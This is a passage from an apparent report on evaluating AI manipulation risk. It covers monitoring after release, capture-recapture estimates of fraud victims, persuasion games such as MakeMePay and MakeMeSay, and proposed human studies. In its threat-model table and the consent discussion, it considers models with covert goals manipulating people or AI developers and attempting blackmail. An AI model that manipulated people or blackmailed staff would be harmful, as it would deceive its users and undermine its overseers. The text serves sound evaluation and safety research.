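Some effects appear only when real actors use a model on real targets. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers methods and independent external assessors for monitoring after release. For manipulation, monitors would need to record the whole path to harm: whom the actor approached, how many people replied, how many did what the actor wanted, and what they lost.

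Counting incidents isn't enough, because a rise may only mean that investigators are looking harder. Comparing two sources would help. Suppose a developer identifies 100 fraud victims from suspicious conversations, banks identify 200 from customers' complaints, and 20 people are on both lists. The developer has found a tenth of the banks' victims. If it has found a tenth of all victims, the total is about

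(100 × 200) / 20 = 1,000.

This assumes that the two ways of finding victims are independent. If both methods easily detect the clumsiest frauds, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

Monitoring avoids the artificiality of an experiment, but the people it follows never agreed to take part. To match their lists, the developer and the banks would have to share customers' names, and the developer would have to search private conversations. An independent body could do the matching and publish only totals. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun, so it works best as a check on a risk that appeared low in earlier tests.

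### A test for each threat model

The table pairs each threat model with the game that comes closest to it and a test that could fill the main gaps.

| Threat model | Closest game | What the game leaves out | Test that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass political influence | Attitude reversal | Real voters, their attention, and how long the effect lasts | Offer the conversation to a random sample of voters, and survey everyone a month later, including those who declined |
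| Fraud and social engineering | MakeMePay | The choice of target, weeks of trust, wary people, and bank checks | An uplift trial on staff who have agreed to phishing drills, followed by monitoring with banks |
| Manipulation of a decision-maker | MakeMeSay, for the hidden aim only | A person who wants advice, a record of good advice, and staff who review decisions | Have working officials make fictional decisions over several weeks with an assistant that is secretly biased for half of them |
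| Manipulation of AI developers | MakeMeSay, for the hidden aim only | Whether the model tries unasked, and an employee with something to lose | Give the model a goal that an employee obstructs and see what it does; separately, test whether staff skip a harmless check when a model asks them to |

Surveying the voters who declined matters because it gives the average effect on everyone the campaign approached, while a study of volunteers gives only the effect on people willing to talk.

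In the last two tests, participants would have to agree in advance to some deception at an unspecified time, as staff do with phishing drills. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so somebody outside the company should handle consent and keep individual results from managers. No ethical version could include blackmail with a real secret, so the best available evidence on blackmail may be whether the model attempts it.

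### What games are still good for

Human studies can take months, and developers change their models far more often. Games are fast and cheap enough for evaluators to use them to screen each new version. Evaluators should run them on a model without refusal training, and with several kinds of target. They should investigate further if a score is unusually high, but even if it is low, they should still run any human study that the threat model calls for.

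Games can also show whether a new version of a model differs from the last one, if the targets, judges, instructions and settings stay the same. Simulated users seem good enough for some of these comparisons. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative techniques rose to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate and 22.3% for the model given only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as with people, but the model told to manipulate had the higher rate in both cases.

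The number of games determines how small a change an evaluator can detect. With 1,600 games per version, as in OpenAI's tests, a difference in win rate of about 3.5 percentage points is statistically significant, but with 50 games the difference has to be about 20 points. Even a reliable increase shows only that the model has become better at the game, so the evaluator should read the transcripts to find out why.

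The third use is deciding when to pay for a human study. Google DeepMind already uses automated tests of general abilities to help decide when a new model version needs its full set of safety tests. Persuasion games could contribute to the same decision if the developer set a rule beforehand, such as running a human study whenever a model's score in any game rises by ten points. The developer should also run human studies on a few randomly chosen versions that didn't trigger the rule. Otherwise it would miss a model that had become better at manipulating people but not at the games.
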